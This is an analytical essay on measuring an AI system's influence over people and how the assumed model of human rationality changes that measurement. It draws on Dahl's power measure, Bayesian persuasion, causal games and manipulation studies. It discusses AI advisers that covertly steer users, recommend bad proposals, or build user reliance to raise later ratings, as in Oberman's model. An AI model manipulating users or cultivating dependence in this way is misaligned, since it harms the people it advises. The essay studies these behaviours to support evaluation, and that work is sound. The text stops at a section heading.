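# How the assumed model of human rationality changes measured AI influence

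## Measuring influence over a person, and where the model of the person enters

An AI system influences a person when what it says or does causes them to do something they would not otherwise have done. Developers and regulators want to measure that influence, for instance to compare the persuasive power of two chatbots or to decide when persuasion has become manipulation. The measurement depends on an assumption, often unstated, about how the person would respond to each thing the AI might do. This assumption is called the response model. Some response models describe a person who always picks the best option given the evidence, others a person who mostly picks the better option but makes mistakes, and others a person who reacts out of habit. The same AI adviser, facing the same decision, can be measured as having no influence under one response model and complete control under another.

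### Dahl's definition

The usual starting point comes from political science. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl tried to make the everyday notion of power measurable. His intuitive version is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In Dahl's example, a man standing on a street corner commands passing drivers to keep to the right, and they all do. Nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. But when a policeman at a junction where traffic normally goes straight orders the cars to turn, and they turn, he has power over the drivers because they would have gone straight without his order.

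Dahl wrote this as a difference of two probabilities. Let w be some act of A's and x some response of B's. The amount of power is then

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w),

where the upright bar means "given that". His example is a president who makes a nationwide television appeal for a tax increase. Suppose the Senate votes for the increase with probability 0.4 if the president makes the appeal, and with probability 0.1 if he does not. The president's power over the Senate, for that response and by that means, is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Dahl invented these figures, as he did those for a student named Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 0.01, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 0.99, and M becomes 0.98.

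The measure runs from −1 to 1. At zero, B's behaviour is statistically independent of A's act. At −1, B reliably does the reverse of what A asks. Dahl's example is a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday morning, but who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) points out that such negative power is still usable, because a father who knows how his son reacts can ask for the opposite of what he wants. An AI system that correctly predicts a person's reactions can do the same, so the relevant behaviour is the person's response to the act the system would actually choose.

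M also ignores intent. Whoever applies M must specify which response counts as positive, but A need not be aiming at that response. For an AI system, the natural choice is the response its objective favours. Its influence score is then the probability that the person responds this way under the AI's chosen behaviour, minus the probability that they do so without the AI's intervention.

### What a causal model adds

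Dahl avoided the word "cause" because he expected it to raise philosophical problems that had no agreed solution. This created a problem when he turned to data. He and two colleagues had ranked 34 United States senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no better evidence of what each senator had worked for before a vote, so they used his recorded vote. A senator who took no position, guessed which way the majority would go and voted that way would rank at the top if he always guessed correctly. His conditional probabilities would match those of a very powerful senator, even though the Senate was influencing him and he influenced nobody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

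Causal models remove the confusion by distinguishing observing a variable from setting it. A causal model consists of variables and arrows, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside and cuts the arrows that normally lead into it, so it can change variables downstream but not upstream. In the chameleon's case, the arrow runs from the majority's leaning to the senator's vote, so forcing him to vote the other way leaves the majority in place, smaller by at most one vote.

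Riker described a similar idea as "recipe" causality, in which A causes B if one can make B happen by making A happen. He thought definitions like Dahl's relied on this notion, and he objected that it treats everything except the thing manipulated as fixed. The notion is mostly suitable for judging an AI system, since the question is what would happen if the system behaved differently. But Riker's objection has force when the system is influencing a person, because people adjust to what they know about the system.

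*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended causal models to cover this. Its models contain chance variables (such as whether a job applicant is hard-working), which have fixed probabilities; utility variables, which record how well each agent does; and decision variables. A decision variable has no probabilities until the agent who controls it adopts a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or the chances of each action, in every situation it may face. The arrows into a decision variable show what the agent can see when choosing but not how it will use that information, so the models also include a "rationality relation", which explicitly links the rest of the game to the decision rules an agent may adopt.

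Their worked example illustrates how much the gap matters. A worker, hard-working or lazy with equal probability, may go to university before applying to a firm whose automated hiring system sees only the worker's education. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and getting a degree lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away. In one of the stable patterns of behaviour, no worker goes to university and the firm hires everyone who applies without a degree. The firm may also have a rule of rejecting graduates, but it loses nothing by this because there are no graduates.

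Suppose an intervention forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. The firm keeps its hiring rule, and the worker can end up with no job and the average cost of a degree, an expected payoff of −1.5. If the firm instead knows of the intervention before it settles its rule, it knows that a graduate is as likely to be hard-working as anyone else. Hiring then brings the firm 0.5 on average, against −0.5 for rejecting, so it hires, and the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The intervention on the worker is the same in both cases, so the difference of 5 in the worker's payoff comes entirely from whether the firm adapts.

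### Both halves of the subtraction need a response model

If an AI adviser takes the place of Dahl's president, Dahl's two probabilities are both predictions before the adviser speaks: what the person will do after hearing the advice, and what they would do without it. Both concern a decision, so both need a rule for how the person decides. A developer estimating a system's influence before release is in this position, as is any AI system that plans by predicting how its user will react. Once the person has heard the advice and acted, the outcome is known, but what they would have done otherwise is not, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision at the same moment without the advice.

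When one AI model influences another, researchers can measure how the influenced model answers without that influence, because they can run it afresh as often as they like. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) describes a test in which one language model, the judge, sorts a text into one of two classes, first alone and then with information from a second model that has labelled the same text and explained its choice. Repeating both rounds many times shows how often the judge picks each label with and without that information. The influence score adds up the positive shifts in these frequencies towards either label. It runs from 0, where the frequencies do not change, to 1, where the judge always reverses its answer.

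Nobody can reset a person in this way, so experimenters compare groups. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question for at least five exchanges with a language model that had a covert goal of moving their view in one direction, while a control group turned over static information cards. All participants then gave a final view and faced choices with real consequences, including one that involved money. The measure of efficacy is Dahl's subtraction applied to groups: the change after talking with the AI compared with the change in the control group.

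The control group's cards were chosen to favour one option. This design is reasonable for measuring what conversation with an AI adds to slanted reading matter, but an AI exactly as persuasive as the cards would score zero, even if the cards had influenced people strongly. The same conversations could score quite differently against a baseline of no information. So even with thousands of participants and no theory of how they think, researchers still have to choose what to compare the AI conversations with.

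An experiment like this replaces the response model with data, but only for the AI behaviour the participants actually met. Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed between domains and between countries, and they warn against carrying a result from one region to another. They also found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far it succeeded in changing minds. I read this as the most direct evidence for the point at issue here:

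 counting what an AI does is no substitute for knowing how people respond to it. For a new system, a new policy or a new population, one is back to predicting, and a prediction needs a model.

### Three scores

Riker compared five formal definitions of power from the 1950s and early 1960s and found at least four distinct meanings among them. Influence, similarly, can be measured in more than one way. Besides the difference of probabilities, work on AI and on persuasion uses a measure of information and a measure of payoff, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same case.

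The information score asks how much one could learn about the person's choice from knowing what the AI did. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a reward for software agents in simulated games. After each move an agent works out the other agent's action probabilities given that move. It then imagines the moves it might have made instead, works out the other agent's probabilities after each, and averages them. The further the actual probabilities lie from this average, the larger the reward. Averaged over everything the agent does, the result is the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

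I = Σ P(a) Σ P(x | a) log₂ [P(x | a) / P(x)],

where a runs over the first agent's actions and x over the second's. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options.

The table below compares the two scores on Dahl's cases. The last column is illustrative and assumes that A acts on half of all occasions.

| Case from Dahl | P(response), A acts | P(response), A does not act | Difference | Information |
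| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite request to Jones | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 bits |
| President's television appeal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 bits |
| Threat to fail Jones | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 bits |
| Request to the contrary son | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 bit |

The son has the highest score in the last column because the information measure ignores direction. His father's request determines what he will do, though not in the way his father hoped. The information score also depends on how often A acts. If the president makes his appeal on one occasion in ten, the score falls from 0.09 bits to 0.04, and if he makes it every time, the score falls to zero, since an observer learns nothing from an act that never varies. The difference stays at 0.3 throughout. An AI adviser that gives everyone the same pitch could therefore change many decisions and still score zero bits.

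The information score needs a response model as much as Dahl's measure does, because it rests on imagined moves. In their first experiment Jaques and colleagues took the other agent's policy directly from the software. In a later one each agent learned to predict the others by watching them. They also argued that influence through messages ought to benefit the listener, since a listener trained only on its own reward is free to ignore messages that do not help it. That holds for a listener who has learned to look after its own interests. It gives little comfort about one who follows advice out of habit. (Empowerment, the quantity at the centre of *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), measures something else again: an agent's control over its own future rather than over other agents.)

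The payoff gain comes from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses what information a receiver will get. It defines the gain from a signal as the sender's expected payoff with it, minus the sender's expected payoff when the receiver gets no information. If an AI system receives 1 when the person does what it wants and 0 when they do not, the payoff gain equals the influence score. Otherwise the two can differ. A sales assistant that earns 100 from a rare large purchase has a payoff gain of 1 if it raises the chance of that purchase from 0.01 to 0.02, but its influence score is only 0.01. The measure also depends on whose payoff is counted. The sociologist Georg Karlsson, whose definition Riker discusses, defines A's power as the range over which A can raise or lower B's reward, which may be large even where A gains nothing.

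### Four kinds of response model

Most response models refer to expected utility, which is the average of how good an option would be in each possible state of the world, weighted by how likely the person thinks each state is:

EU(a) = Σ μ(s) u(a, s).

Here a is an option, s is a state of the world, μ(s) is the probability the person assigns to s, and u(a, s) is the value to the person of choosing a in state s.

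The simplest response model is a fixed table of the person's probability of making each choice after each possible AI action. The table stays the same whatever policy the AI adopts. A perfectly rational person updates their beliefs on new evidence by Bayes' rule and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility given the AI's policy. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, but not always, and a parameter β sets how strongly their choices depend on utility. A level-k person thinks only a limited number of steps ahead and chooses the best reply to an opponent they assume thinks one step fewer.

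### The approval case

A small invented example lets us work through all four by hand. An AI adviser's goal is to get a person to approve a proposal, whether it is good or bad. The proposal is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7, and the person knows these odds. Approving a good proposal gives the person +1, approving a bad one gives −1, and rejecting gives 0 either way. The adviser observes whether the proposal is good.

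If the person believes with probability μ that the proposal is good, the expected gain from approving is

μ × 1 + (1 − μ) × (−1) = 2μ − 1.

This is positive when μ is above one half and negative when it is below. At the starting belief of 0.3 it is −0.4.

The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge thinks the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so convicting beats acquitting by μ − (1 − μ), which is again 2μ − 1. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) calls this the "workhorse example" of the literature on such problems. The prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result honestly, whereas the adviser already knows the answer and picks a rule for what to say. If the adviser's rule is fixed and the person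 knows it before choosing, the two problems are mathematically the same. Economists call this condition commitment. It is a strong assumption for an AI system, because users rarely know how the system decides what to tell them.

Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to change what people do: altering their incentives, making an act easier, and giving them information. Dahl's threat to fail Jones alters incentives. The adviser in the approval case cannot pay the person, threaten them or fill in the form for them, so any influence it has depends on how they respond to its advice.

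Suppose the adviser can say "approve" or "reject". Its policy then consists of two numbers: x, the chance that it says "approve" when the proposal is good, and y, the chance that it says so when the proposal is bad. Overall it says "approve" with probability q = 0.3x + 0.7y. Write r(approve) and r(reject) for the person's chance of approving after each piece of advice, and r(none) for their chance of approving with no adviser at all. Then

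influence score = q × r(approve) + (1 − q) × r(reject) − r(none).

The adviser controls x and y, and the response model determines everything else on the right-hand side. In a fixed response table, the three r's are constants. For a person who knows the policy and reasons about it, r(approve) and r(reject) change with x and y, because a recommendation provides no evidence if the adviser recommends everything.

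Even r(none), which doesn't depend on the adviser, varies with the model of the person. A perfectly rational person never approves unaided because the expected gain is −0.4, so the baseline is 0 and any approval the adviser obtains counts in full towards its score. A person who chooses at random approves half the time, which caps the score at 0.5. A person who always approves has a baseline of 1, so no adviser can score above 0.

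## A fixed response compared with a perfectly rational person

Suppose the person in the approval case always follows the adviser's recommendation to approve or reject. They might do this out of habit, or because they have worked out that the adviser recommends only good proposals. While the adviser stays honest, habit and reasoning lead to the same choices, so an observer can't tell which is at work. Once the adviser starts recommending bad proposals as well, a person acting from habit keeps approving, while a person who reasons about the adviser's policy may stop. A fixed response table describes the person acting from habit, and the perfectly rational person is the extreme case of someone who reasons about the policy.

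### The person as a table

A fixed response table contains no beliefs or wants. A developer can build one just by recording what the AI did and what people did afterwards, then counting the responses. With an honest adviser, the table is r(approve) = 1 and r(reject) = 0.

The influence reward that Jaques and colleagues gave their software agents rests on a table of this kind. If agent k takes action a, and agent j then takes action x with probability P(x | a), the reward to k for that one move is

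D = Σ P(x | a) log₂ [P(x | a) / P(x)].

As in the information score, P(x) is j's average response over the moves k might have made. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the approval case with an honest adviser, the person approves 30% of the time, so saying "approve" scores log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits and saying "reject" scores log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits. The rarer message scores higher because it moves the person further from their average behaviour.

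Jaques and colleagues describe the average P(x) as the policy j would follow if it ignored k. The baseline in Dahl's subtraction is instead what j would do if k were absent. Because these baselines differ, an adviser that gives everyone the same pitch can change many decisions and still score zero bits.

In experiments where agents had to learn to predict one another by watching, Jaques and colleagues gave the influence reward only when the other agent was in view, because the predictions were less reliable otherwise. A company that predicts how its users will react has a similar problem, because it has fewer records of past behaviour for some situations than for others.

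Whether the probabilities come from j's own policy or from a learned prediction of it, the calculation estimates how j would respond to a different action while holding j's rule for responding fixed. It leaves out how that rule might change if the other agent behaved differently. In one of the experiments, a game where agents collect apples, an agent trained with the influence reward had learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent, which could not see the apple, took the movement as a sign that there was one and changed its plans. This response made sense only because the first agent stood still when there were no apples. If the first agent had started to wander at random, the old probabilities would still have predicted that its movements changed the other agent's plans, and that prediction would have been correct until the other agent learned that movement no longer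 signalled an apple.

Jaques and colleagues recognised this for messages. They noted that a speaker who repeatedly lies to the same listener loses influence over time, so lying brings no advantage, but that this may not hold when the two meet only once. Their listeners kept learning throughout training. Across 100 training set-ups, agents that were more open to influence through messages also received more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. A speaker's influence rose above its own average on fewer than one time step in ten, because listeners responded only when doing so benefited them. A table can describe such a listener at one moment, but not while the speaker's policy is changing.

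### A share of behaviour that follows advice

A simpler table has a single number in it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks whether an AI that can only give advice is safe for that reason, since people are free to ignore it. In each round of the model, the person acts as the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

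P(action) = (1 − ε) × P(action with no AI) + ε × P(action the message directs).

The number ε is the compliance share. In the approval case, the person would reject if left alone, so an adviser that always says "approve" gets approval at rate ε, which is also its influence score. If the person would approve unaided with probability r(none), the score is ε × (1 − r(none)). Oberman proves more generally that no message can shift the probability of any outcome by more than ε in a single round.

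Small shifts in each round can add up. Oberman shows that a person who sticks to their own best plan loses at most ε/(1 − γ)² in total value, where the discount factor γ is the weight on a reward one round later. At γ = 0.95, this bound is informative only if the person follows less than 5% of the advice.

Oberman's main addition is that the share changes with use:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

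Here η is the amount by which a message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone. If η = 0.01 for each message and δ = 0, a person who begins with no reliance follows half of all advice after 69 messages.

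An AI that earns high ratings from users who rely on it may therefore have a reason to build reliance. In Oberman's worked example, a message that builds reliance lowers the AI's immediate ratings by 0.1, and full reliance adds 1 to its ratings in every later round. With γ = 0.95, the AI does best by simply answering when sessions last at most 15 rounds, but at 16 rounds it does better by building some reliance first. If the relationship has no end, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the share passes 0.47, and only answers from then on. A test that measures ε only at launch would miss this. Oberman proves that no limit on the eventual loss can be derived from the launch figure without also considering the length of the relationship.

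However, the model leaves out reasoning about the advice. Oberman gives the example of a driver who hears an unexpected instruction to turn, infers that there is traffic ahead, and picks a third route. A person in the model can't do this, because their own plan, however good, can't depend on what the AI says. The formula for ε also has no term for the quality of the advice, so the person comes to rely equally on two advisers whose messages have the same η, even if one is honest and the other recommends everything. The compliance share represents growing habit reasonably well, but it can't represent suspicion.

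### Decision rules that respond to other decision rules

To represent a person who does adapt, the model has to let the person's decision rule change. Hammond and colleagues do this by adding a second layer of variables to a causal game, and they call the result a mechanised game. Each variable in the original game gets a new variable that holds the rule generating its values. The new variable holds the probabilities for a chance variable and the payoffs for a utility variable. For a decision, the new variable is called a decision-rule variable, and its value is the agent's whole rule for making that decision.

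Arrows in the upper layer show what each agent takes into account when choosing a decision rule. In the approval case, an arrow from the adviser's decision rule to the person's means that how the person responds depends on the adviser's policy. If no arrows lead into the person's decision rule, the person is modelled as a fixed response table. The table is therefore a special case of the mechanised game, and using it means assuming that the adviser's policy, the odds and the payoffs have no effect on how people respond to a given message.

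The arrows show only that one rule depends on another. The rationality relation gives the form of the dependence. For every combination of the things the agent takes into account, it lists the decision rules the agent may adopt. The list must contain at least one rule, and it may contain several, because an agent can be indifferent between them. For a perfectly rational person, Hammond and colleagues use the best-response relation. In the approval case it reads

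π is allowed, given the adviser's policy π_A, if and only if E[U | π, π_A] ≥ E[U | π′, π_A] for every other rule π′,

where U is the person's utility and E[U | π, π_A] is its average value when the person uses rule π and the adviser uses π_A. If each agent makes one decision and every agent's rule satisfies this relation at the same time, the result is a Nash equilibrium: no agent can do better by changing its own rule alone.

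The framework also allows other assumptions about people. Hammond and colleagues mention agents that settle for a rule within some small distance of the best one, for instance because finding the best takes too much computation. In a footnote they add that one could specify agents who act at random, or who choose whatever is worst for them. A researcher can therefore keep a game fixed and swap one model of the person for another, but the framework does not establish which model is true of people.

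The upper layer formalizes the difference between a firm that knows of an intervention and one that does not, as in the job-market example of the previous section. An intervention made after the agents have settled their policies changes what happens but not their decision rules. An intervention made earlier acts on the upper layer, and the agents adapt to it. Suppose a lottery sends each worker to university with probability one half, whether the worker is hard-working or lazy, and the firm knows this before it sets its hiring rule. A degree then carries no information about the worker, so the firm does best to hire everyone. The worker's expected payoff is 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25. Workers do not behave as they do under the lottery in any equilibrium of the original game, so an analyst with perfect records of those equilibria would still need an assumption about the firm's reasoning to reach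 this figure.

When an update changes an AI product's behaviour, normally some users learn of the change and others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the method to such cases, where each agent knows about a different subset of the interventions. Suppose an honest adviser, whose users are all perfectly rational, switches to saying "approve" every time. A fraction v of the users hear about the switch, and the rest still believe the adviser is honest. The informed users reject everything and the others approve everything, so the influence score is 1 − v, the fraction who haven't heard about the switch.

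### Solving the approval case

The figures in this part are illustrative calculations, not measurements. Assume that the adviser always says "approve" when the proposal is good, and let y be the chance that it also says so when the proposal is bad. It then says "approve" with overall probability 0.3 + 0.7y. By Bayes' rule, a person who knows the policy and hears "approve" believes that the proposal is good with probability

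μ = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7y).

As before, the rational person does better by approving only if μ is above one half, and is indifferent at exactly one half. The value of μ is at least one half exactly when y ≤ 3/7, or about 0.43. The fixed-response person follows a table fitted while the adviser was honest, and approves after every "approve" regardless of y. With no adviser, both kinds of person reject, so the influence score equals the approval rate.

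| When the adviser says "approve" | Belief after "approve" | Approval rate, fixed table | Approval rate, rational person who knows the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good proposals only | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Good proposals and 3/7 of bad ones | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 if ties go to approval, otherwise 0 |
| Good proposals and half of bad ones | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0 |
| All proposals | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |

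For every y below 3/7, the two models give the same answer, so the fixed table would perfectly fit any amount of data a developer collected on advisers in that range. The models differ only when the adviser's policy is worse than this, which is where their accuracy matters most for a safety evaluation. An adviser that recommends everything has complete control under the fixed table and none under the rational model.

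The rational person in the last column knows the adviser's policy. If they still believe the adviser is honest, they approve every time, and their score of 1.00 matches the fixed table's. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the switch is then an intervention after the person has settled on a policy. So the gap between 1 and 0 has as much to do with what the person knows as with how well they reason. (A person who always takes the adviser at its word is, in level-k terms, a level-1 reasoner.)

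Repeated use tends to close the gap. Suppose a rational person is 99% sure that the adviser is honest and sees a 1% chance that it recommends everything. They see a series of unrelated proposals and never learn how the earlier ones turned out. The probability that an honest adviser would say "approve" five times in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, while an adviser that recommends everything always would. After four recommendations in a row, the person thinks the current proposal is good with probability 0.61 and approves it. After the fifth, that probability is 0.44, and they reject the proposal. A fixed table would have been right about the person's first four decisions and wrong from the fifth recommendation on.

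If the adviser commits to a policy and the person knows it, the adviser's best choice is y = 3/7, which gives an approval rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.60. No wording can raise this rate, because a rational person's beliefs after the various messages must average out to their starting belief of 0.3. Each approval requires a belief of at least 0.5. If the person approves a share q of the time, those occasions contribute at least 0.5q to the average, so 0.5q can't exceed 0.3 and q can't exceed 0.6. To reach this limit, the adviser must leave the person with a belief of exactly 0.5 whenever they approve, and certain that the proposal is bad whenever they reject.

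This is the result of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and understands exactly how the prosecutor designs investigations, yet convicts 60% of them. In the approval case, half of the proposals the person approves are bad, and the person's average payoff is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. They would also get 0 with no adviser, but 0.3 per proposal with an honest one. How much influence the adviser has is a separate question from whether it has manipulated the person.

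The 0.60 depends on the adviser's commitment. Suppose instead that the adviser can choose what to say each time, and the person knows this. If the person acted on the word "approve", the adviser would gain by saying it about every proposal, including bad ones, and the word would carry no information. A rational person foresees this and ignores the adviser, so the influence score is 0. Jaques and colleagues cite a classic result of this type by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which less information gets through as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

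Mishra and colleagues represent commitment as an intervention that fixes one agent's decision rule and lets the others see it. Their example is a game between a leader, who picks top or bottom, and a follower, who picks left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower picks left | Follower picks right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader picks top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader picks bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

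Without commitment, the leader picks top, because top gives a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower then picks left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. Committing to an even mixture of top and bottom gives the leader 3.5, and the best possible commitment, top with probability 2/3, gives 3.67. A commitment the follower can't see doesn't help, because the follower still picks left. (Mishra and colleagues' text gives the leader's payoff from secretly committing to bottom as 2, but their payoffs make it 1.) The leader gains only by changing how the follower reasons, and a fixed table rules that out.

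### The case for the rational model

Once an analyst has specified what the person believes and wants, and what they know of the AI's policy, the best-response relation determines the person's response, except when options tie, with no parameters to estimate. A fixed table needs a figure for every action the AI might take, and Oberman's model needs starting values and rates of change for reliance. An analyst with that much freedom can often make a model fit whatever happened, or choose figures that make a product look harmless. This is harder with the rational model, but there is still some room for it because the analyst has to guess the person's beliefs and wants.

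The model of a perfectly rational person also predicts a response to any policy an analyst can write down, including one nobody has tried, because it assumes the person responds optimally to that policy. A table of fixed responses has no row for a message the AI has never sent, and its existing rows may become wrong when the AI's policy changes. The rational model therefore has an advantage for an AI system more capable than its predecessors, since the policies that matter most are likely to be ones for which no data exist.

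Finally, the rational model gives a standard for judging other responses, even if nobody meets it. A rational person who knows the adviser's policy can always ignore the advice, so on average it can't leave them worse off than having no adviser. Someone who follows the fixed table while the adviser recommends everything loses 0.4 per proposal. That loss measures what they give up by not reasoning about the policy.

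### The case against it

If the person is assumed to be perfectly rational, small changes can make measured influence jump. An adviser that recommends 42% of bad proposals gets approval 59% of the time. At 43% it gets none, because the person's belief that the proposal is good after hearing "approve" falls from just over one half to just under. Small changes in the person's starting belief can have a similar effect. If they start out thinking that proposals are good with probability 0.49, the best committed adviser can get approval 98% of the time, against a baseline of zero, for a score of 0.98. If they start at 0.51, they approve without advice, so the baseline is 1 and the score can't rise above 0. A difference of two percentage points in starting belief, too small for anyone to measure, separates almost complete influence from none. It is hard to believe that real people, let alone whole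 populations of users, behave like this.

Ties cause a related problem. The best committed policy leaves the person exactly indifferent, so the result depends on what they then choose, and the best-response relation allows any of the tied choices. Economists usually assume that an indifferent person does what the sender wants. This assumption matters little in the approval case, because an adviser that recommends slightly fewer bad proposals gets nearly the same result without it. But the exact policy is sensitive to small changes in the person's starting belief. If that belief is 0.29 instead of 0.30, the adviser that recommends 3/7 of bad proposals leaves them with a belief of 0.49, and its score drops from 0.60 to 0.

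The leader in Mishra and colleagues' example faces the same risk. Under the leader's best commitment, the follower gets 2/3 from either left or right, and the calculation assumes that they choose right. If they chose left, the leader would get 1.67 instead of 3.67, which is less than the 2 available without any commitment. An AI system that planned using the rational model would tend to choose policies like this, where its prediction is least reliable.

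The most serious objection is that the rational model can't register some kinds of influence at all. To a perfectly rational person, a message matters only for the information it carries about the world. Suppose the adviser phrases its recommendation warmly for half of its users and coldly for the other half, choosing at random. Since the phrasing carries no information about the proposal, both groups form the same belief and make the same choice. Or suppose the adviser repeats every recommendation five times. The first "approve" carries all the information, so the other four don't change the person's belief. The assumption of rationality therefore guarantees, without any experiment, that framing and repetition score zero. The manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted would also score zero, except where they conveyed information.

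This makes the rational model a poor tool for testing whether an AI influences people by such means, because the score is zero whether or not it does. A fixed table is crude but works better here. It can have one row for the warm wording and another for the cold, so the data show any difference in how people respond to the two.

### Power over what people want

Political theorists had a version of this dispute long before anyone applied it to AI. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) criticises attempts to define power using rational choice theory, which explains social life through the strategic decisions of people pursuing given preferences. It starts from the philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between an actor's luck, the probability of getting what they want without trying, and their decisiveness, the amount by which trying raises that probability. In the approval case, luck is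 r(none) and decisiveness is the influence score, so an adviser whose users would have approved anyway is lucky and has no influence.

Lukes and Haglund mainly criticize the political scientist Keith Dowding, who defined social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. They object that this definition takes people's preferences as given and covers only how the powerful change the options. Power can also shape preferences. People may stop wanting what they think they can't have, and censorship may leave them with false beliefs. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of mine-owners and miners in the Appalachians, where open conflict eventually gave way to acquiescence. Someone who observed only that later stage would see miners doing what they wanted and owners with no need to intervene.

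The same thing can happen in the approval case. Suppose months of conversation with the adviser have raised the value the person places on approving a good proposal from 1 to 2.5, while the value of approving a bad one is still −1. Their expected gain from approving unaided is now 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 = 0.05, so they approve every proposal without asking the adviser. The baseline is therefore 1 and the adviser's influence score is 0, and the more the adviser has changed what the person wants, the more its success looks like luck.

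Some of Lukes and Haglund's other complaints apply less well to AI. They argue that power need not be intentional, but Dahl's measure already ignores intent. They also point out that people obey a judge because they accept the institution's rules, whatever they want themselves. A user may similarly defer to an AI system because an employer has made it the official source of advice, and such obedience looks more like a row in a fixed table than a best response.

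Lukes and Haglund's own account includes part of the rational-choice side's reply. In a chapter on preferences and objective interests in an earlier book, Dowding accepted that people can be wrong about what serves them. In one of his examples, a voter opposes nuclear power because experts have wrongly described it as dangerous and expensive. In another, the people of Gary, Indiana, may have put up with pollution from the local steelworks because cleaner air threatened their jobs. Their real interest lay in pollution controls that applied everywhere, so that no single town lost out. Dowding claimed that this preserved the core of Lukes's view without giving up a framework based on observable behaviour. Lukes and Haglund agree that researchers must show that power is at work and not assume it, and a narrow definition makes that easier.

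Bayesian persuasion strengthens the reply because the prosecutor doubles the conviction rate without changing anyone's incentives. A theory of rational agents can therefore cover influence over beliefs as well as over options. The objection about desires is harder to answer. It shows that a baseline taken after the AI has acted can hide most of the AI's influence. It doesn't show that people fail to maximise, since the person who now values good proposals at 2.5 is still maximising perfectly well.

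One remedy is to take the baseline from the start of the relationship. Oberman compares what the person can secure later with what they could have secured at the outset, judging both by what they originally wanted. However, Oberman holds those wants fixed and leaves changes in them to future work. In a mechanised game, an analyst could add the person's tastes as a chance variable and draw an arrow to it from the adviser's messages. The best-response relation doesn't determine how far each message changes those tastes, so the analyst would have to get the figures from data, as with a fixed table.

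## Boltzmann-rational choice and quantal response

The rational model's sudden jumps come from assuming that people always pick the better option, however small its advantage. A common way to avoid this is to keep the person's beliefs and wants the same but add noise to the choice. The person then sometimes picks a worse option, and is more likely to do so when it is only slightly worse.

### The formula

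A Boltzmann-rational person chooses option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b)),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every available option b, including a. If β is zero, all options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1.

With two options, only the gap between their expected utilities matters. If g is the expected utility of approving minus that of rejecting, then

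P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βg)).

The probability of approval follows an S-shaped curve in g. It is one half when g is zero, where the curve is steepest, and flattens towards 0 and 1 on either side. At β = 5, a person who would gain 0.2 by approving does so 73% of the time, and a person who would lose 0.2 does so 27% of the time.

The formula goes back to *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Luce gave each option a positive number for its desirability, and set the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total desirability. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Boltzmann formula follows if desirability grows exponentially with the option's value. The economist Daniel McFadden later made the same rule, under the name "logit", a standard tool for analysing choices such as how people travel to work. McKelvey and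 Palfrey brought it into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). Economists usually write λ for β, and use "quantal response" for any noisy best response in which better options are more likely to be chosen.

### Two kinds of pressure

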